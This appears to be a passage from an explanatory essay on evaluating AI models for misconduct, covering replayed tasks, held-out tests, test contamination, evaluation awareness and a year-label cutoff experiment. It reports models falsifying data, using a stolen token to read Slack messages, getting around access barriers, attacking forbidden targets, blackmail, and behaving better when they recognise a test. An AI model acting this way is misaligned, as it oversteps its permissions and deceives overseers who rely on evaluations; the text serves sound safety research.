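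Detecting rare failures requires large tests, even when the developer knows where to look. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task. At that rate, there would have been an 84 percent chance of no falsification in a test of 100 runs.

### Replaying real work

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI tested it on 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, the researchers kept the earlier conversation and had the new model produce the final turn, while a language model simulated the tools' responses. Another model then looked for misconduct and flagged 34 of Astra's turns as serious, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and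 used it to read Slack messages.

Less serious flags also fell overall, from 19.46 to 13.62 percent of tasks, but this total doesn't show that flags for searching for credentials became more frequent.

With replays, nobody has to guess what users will ask, but the replays have to be realistic. When a judge model compared Astra's replays with the originals, it mistook the replay for the real one 42.6 percent of the time; 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI also warns that its employees' work differs from its customers'. Replays are also limited to tasks that someone has already asked for.

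### Keeping whole kinds of task out

If a developer sets aside a random tenth of the suite as a test, the test will contain the same kinds of task as training. It can show whether the model has memorised its training tasks, but not how the model behaves in a gap. To test that, the developer has to leave a whole kind of task out of training. For instance, they might train the email assistant on misdirected prices and contracts, then test it on misdirected medical records.

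OpenAI wrote some of its tests after Astra's training had finished, so the model could not have trained on them. One tests whether a model respects a barrier it meets during a task, such as an access error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent.

Another test gave models very hard hacking challenges, with an easier target nearby that they had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI had penalised cheating on other tasks but had built no training tasks to match this test, so the result is some evidence of transfer. Yet Astra did attack an out-of-bounds target in the AI Security Institute's challenges, which also combined a hard hacking problem with a tempting target, so a score of zero on one held-out test does not rule out a serious failure on a similar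 one.

A drawback of holding tasks out is that the model gets no practice on them. For the most harmful failures, the developer can train on some versions of the situation and hold out others that differ in setting and format.

### Why training on a test spoils it

A test score is useful because it is evidence of how a model behaves in situations the test doesn't contain. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to behave well in general or only on familiar tasks. A model that behaves well in general would pass a certain held-out test 95 percent of the time, and one that behaves well only on familiar tasks would pass 10 percent. If the model passes, the probability that it behaves well in general rises from 50 to about 90 percent.

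Now suppose the developer trains on scenarios from the test until either kind of model would pass 95 percent of the time. A pass then doesn't change the probability. The training may have improved the model's conduct in general, but this test can no longer show whether it did.

Choosing between models by their test scores spoils the test more slowly. If a developer makes 20 narrowly trained versions, each with an independent 10 percent chance of passing, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will pass. Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets by their effect on the honeypot tests, so the winning datasets' scores may be slightly too high. This is a good reason to check the winner on something else, as they did with their broader assessment.

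Tests of ability have the same problem. According to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the model had trained on both the public training and public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Anthropic therefore reported the model's score on a semi-private set it had not trained on.

### The same score from two models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both scored at or close to zero on the blackmail test, but of the two, only Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the test, as Haiku 4.5 also had. Sonnet 4.5's score was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in situations very different from those scenarios, where it behaved worse than Opus 4.5 and both later Claude 4.6 models.

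Opus 4.5's score is better evidence of good conduct in general, but it is still imperfect because descriptions of a published test may appear in a model's pretraining data. To avoid this, Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models pretrained before the blackmail study was published.

They think training on a test is sensible when the fault is narrow, such as vulnerability to one known jailbreak, because the test may then cover the whole fault. But they saw blackmail as a symptom of something much broader.

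### Models that recognise a test

A model can also spoil a test by recognising it. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, a Transformer news article on Anthropic's findings, reports that the blackmail emails activated internal features related to fake or suspicious situations. When researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so some of the improvement was real. Ryan Greenblatt and Alexa Pan were among the critics who blamed the model's awareness of being tested on training with alignment tests.

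Later system cards suggest that recognition has become more common:

- In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.
- Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, appeared to let awareness of a test shape a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts. The figure was 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5.
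- GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of the replayed Codex tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo Research's tests at the highest reasoning setting, it did so in 50.6 percent of runs.

These rates can't be compared across companies because they come from different methods. Counting how often a model mentions being tested can also mislead. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model mentioned tests less than its predecessor but could often recognise them without saying so.

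The cards give less information about what matters most, which is how recognition changes behaviour. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the Mythos 5.2 card estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that removing awareness increases covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduces it. In one partial check, OpenAI left out the replays in which either model mentioned being evaluated, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol.

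A simple calculation shows how much could be at stake. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, which it does in a share q of runs, and misbehaves at rate b otherwise. The test then measures

$(1-q)\,b$

If the measured rate is 1 percent, the true rate b is 2 percent when q is 0.5 and 20 percent when q is 0.95. Models don't always say when they recognise a test, so a developer may not know which estimate is closer to the truth. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about its grading much like tests it saw in training.

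### Retraining on recent tasks

A developer could regularly sample recent real tasks, grade the model's work on them, and train on the results, rather than guess what the suite lacks. Vivek Hebbar described this in 2025 under the name online training. It is attractive because new kinds of work enter the suite without anyone having to think of them first.

The developer still needs access to users' tasks and a way to grade them. The sample of tasks will also miss some rare situations. If something happens once in 10,000 jobs, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10 percent chance of including it. And however often the developer retrains, the model will be used on tasks newer than any it trained on. Real tasks contain many clues to their date, such as a software version or the news mentioned in an email, so a model could in principle behave differently on these newer tasks.

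### The year-label experiment

Barzdukas and colleagues built a model to show how this could go wrong. They used the same small Gemma model and school science questions as in their Alice and Bob experiment, but labelled each question with a year from 2024 to 2027. They then invented three policies, Cutoff-2024, Cutoff-2025 and Cutoff-2026, each of which answers questions labelled up to the year in its name and refuses later ones. All three refuse questions labelled 2027.

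The researchers taught the model this mixture with 6,753 examples, of which 80 percent came from Cutoff-2024, 15 percent from Cutoff-2025 and 5 percent from Cutoff-2026. They then ran two rounds of reinforcement learning, each with 500 questions, to imitate yearly updates.

| Stage | Most common policy | Its share | Accuracy on 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | Cutoff-2024 | 78% | 0% |
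| After training on 2025 | Cutoff-2025 | 81% | 0% |
| After training on 2026 | Cutoff-2026 | 96% | 0% |

Each round improved accuracy on the year it used, so a developer looking only at that year would have thought the updates were working. But the model never answered a 2027 question correctly, although those questions were no harder.

Cutoff-2026 also answers every question from 2025, so the first round could have favoured it just as well. But it started out much rarer than Cutoff-2025, and policy selection tends to favour the more common of two policies that earn the same reward. The model therefore moved forward one year at a time.

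After training the model on questions from 2025, the developer could have exposed the problem by testing it on questions from 2026 before using any of them for training. The model would have refused most of them. In real updates, a developer can do the same by scoring the current model on each new month's tasks before adding them to the suite. That score is the best available estimate of how the next model will do on the following month's tasks.

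### How far this applies to real updates

As in the Alice and Bob experiment, the failure was built into the mixture. This experiment shows that repeated updates can each succeed without improving performance on the next period. It does not measure how often this happens in ordinary models, which have not learned to refuse questions because of a date.

Suppose the mixture had also contained a rare, general policy that answers in every year. It would have tied with Cutoff-2025 and Cutoff-2026 in the first round, and with Cutoff-2026 in the second. In a third round, on 2027 tasks, only the general policy would have earned reward. If the number of cutoffs is limited, retraining eventually leaves no cutoff policy that still earns reward, provided the general policy is still common enough to appear among the model's attempts.

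Barzdukas and colleagues worried that a deceptive model might follow a rule that is harder to remove: "behave well on tasks from before my training ended, and otherwise pursue my own aims". Each update could then change the model's estimate of when its training ended without changing the rule, which earns full reward in every round. Instead of this rule, their own model has three fixed cutoffs that produce a similar outward pattern. They also point out that models with no hostile aims might show the same pattern.

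Most failures on new tasks will have more ordinary causes. If the email assistant gives outdated advice about a tax rule that changed last month, it lacks a fact, and training on last month's tasks may well supply it. To check whether the date itself is causing failures, a tester could take old tasks whose right answers don't depend on the date and change only the dates. If the model does worse on a 2025 contract when the contract is redated to 2027, the date is affecting its behaviour.

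### Different remedies for kind and time

When a suite lacks a kind of task because nobody can grade it well, collecting more examples won't help much. Barzdukas and colleagues recommend that developers invest in ways to give reliable training signals on arbitrary tasks, if such failures prove reasonably likely. For the misdirected price list, developers could have experienced people judge a few hundred responses, then check a grading model against those judgements before using it at scale. Anthropic's trouble with its chat reward model shows why the check matters.

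Better grading doesn't help with tasks that don't exist yet. For gaps in time, Barzdukas and colleagues suggest minimising the information about dates in prompts, so that a model has less to base a cutoff on. It is easy to remove a date label from the top of a science question, but harder to remove dates from an inbox, because the assistant has to know what day it is to win a contract by Friday, and the emails would reveal the approximate date even without timestamps.

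Developers could also set some training tasks a few years in the future. A policy that refuses or misbehaves after a certain year would then lose reward immediately, just as the agent that always ran right lost reward once some levels had the coin elsewhere. This would work only if the model sometimes behaved well on the future-dated tasks, since otherwise there would be no good behaviour to reinforce. The cues would also have to be ones that developers can fake convincingly. They can change the year on a contract, for example, but they don't know the products, prices and laws that would appear in a real inbox from 2029.
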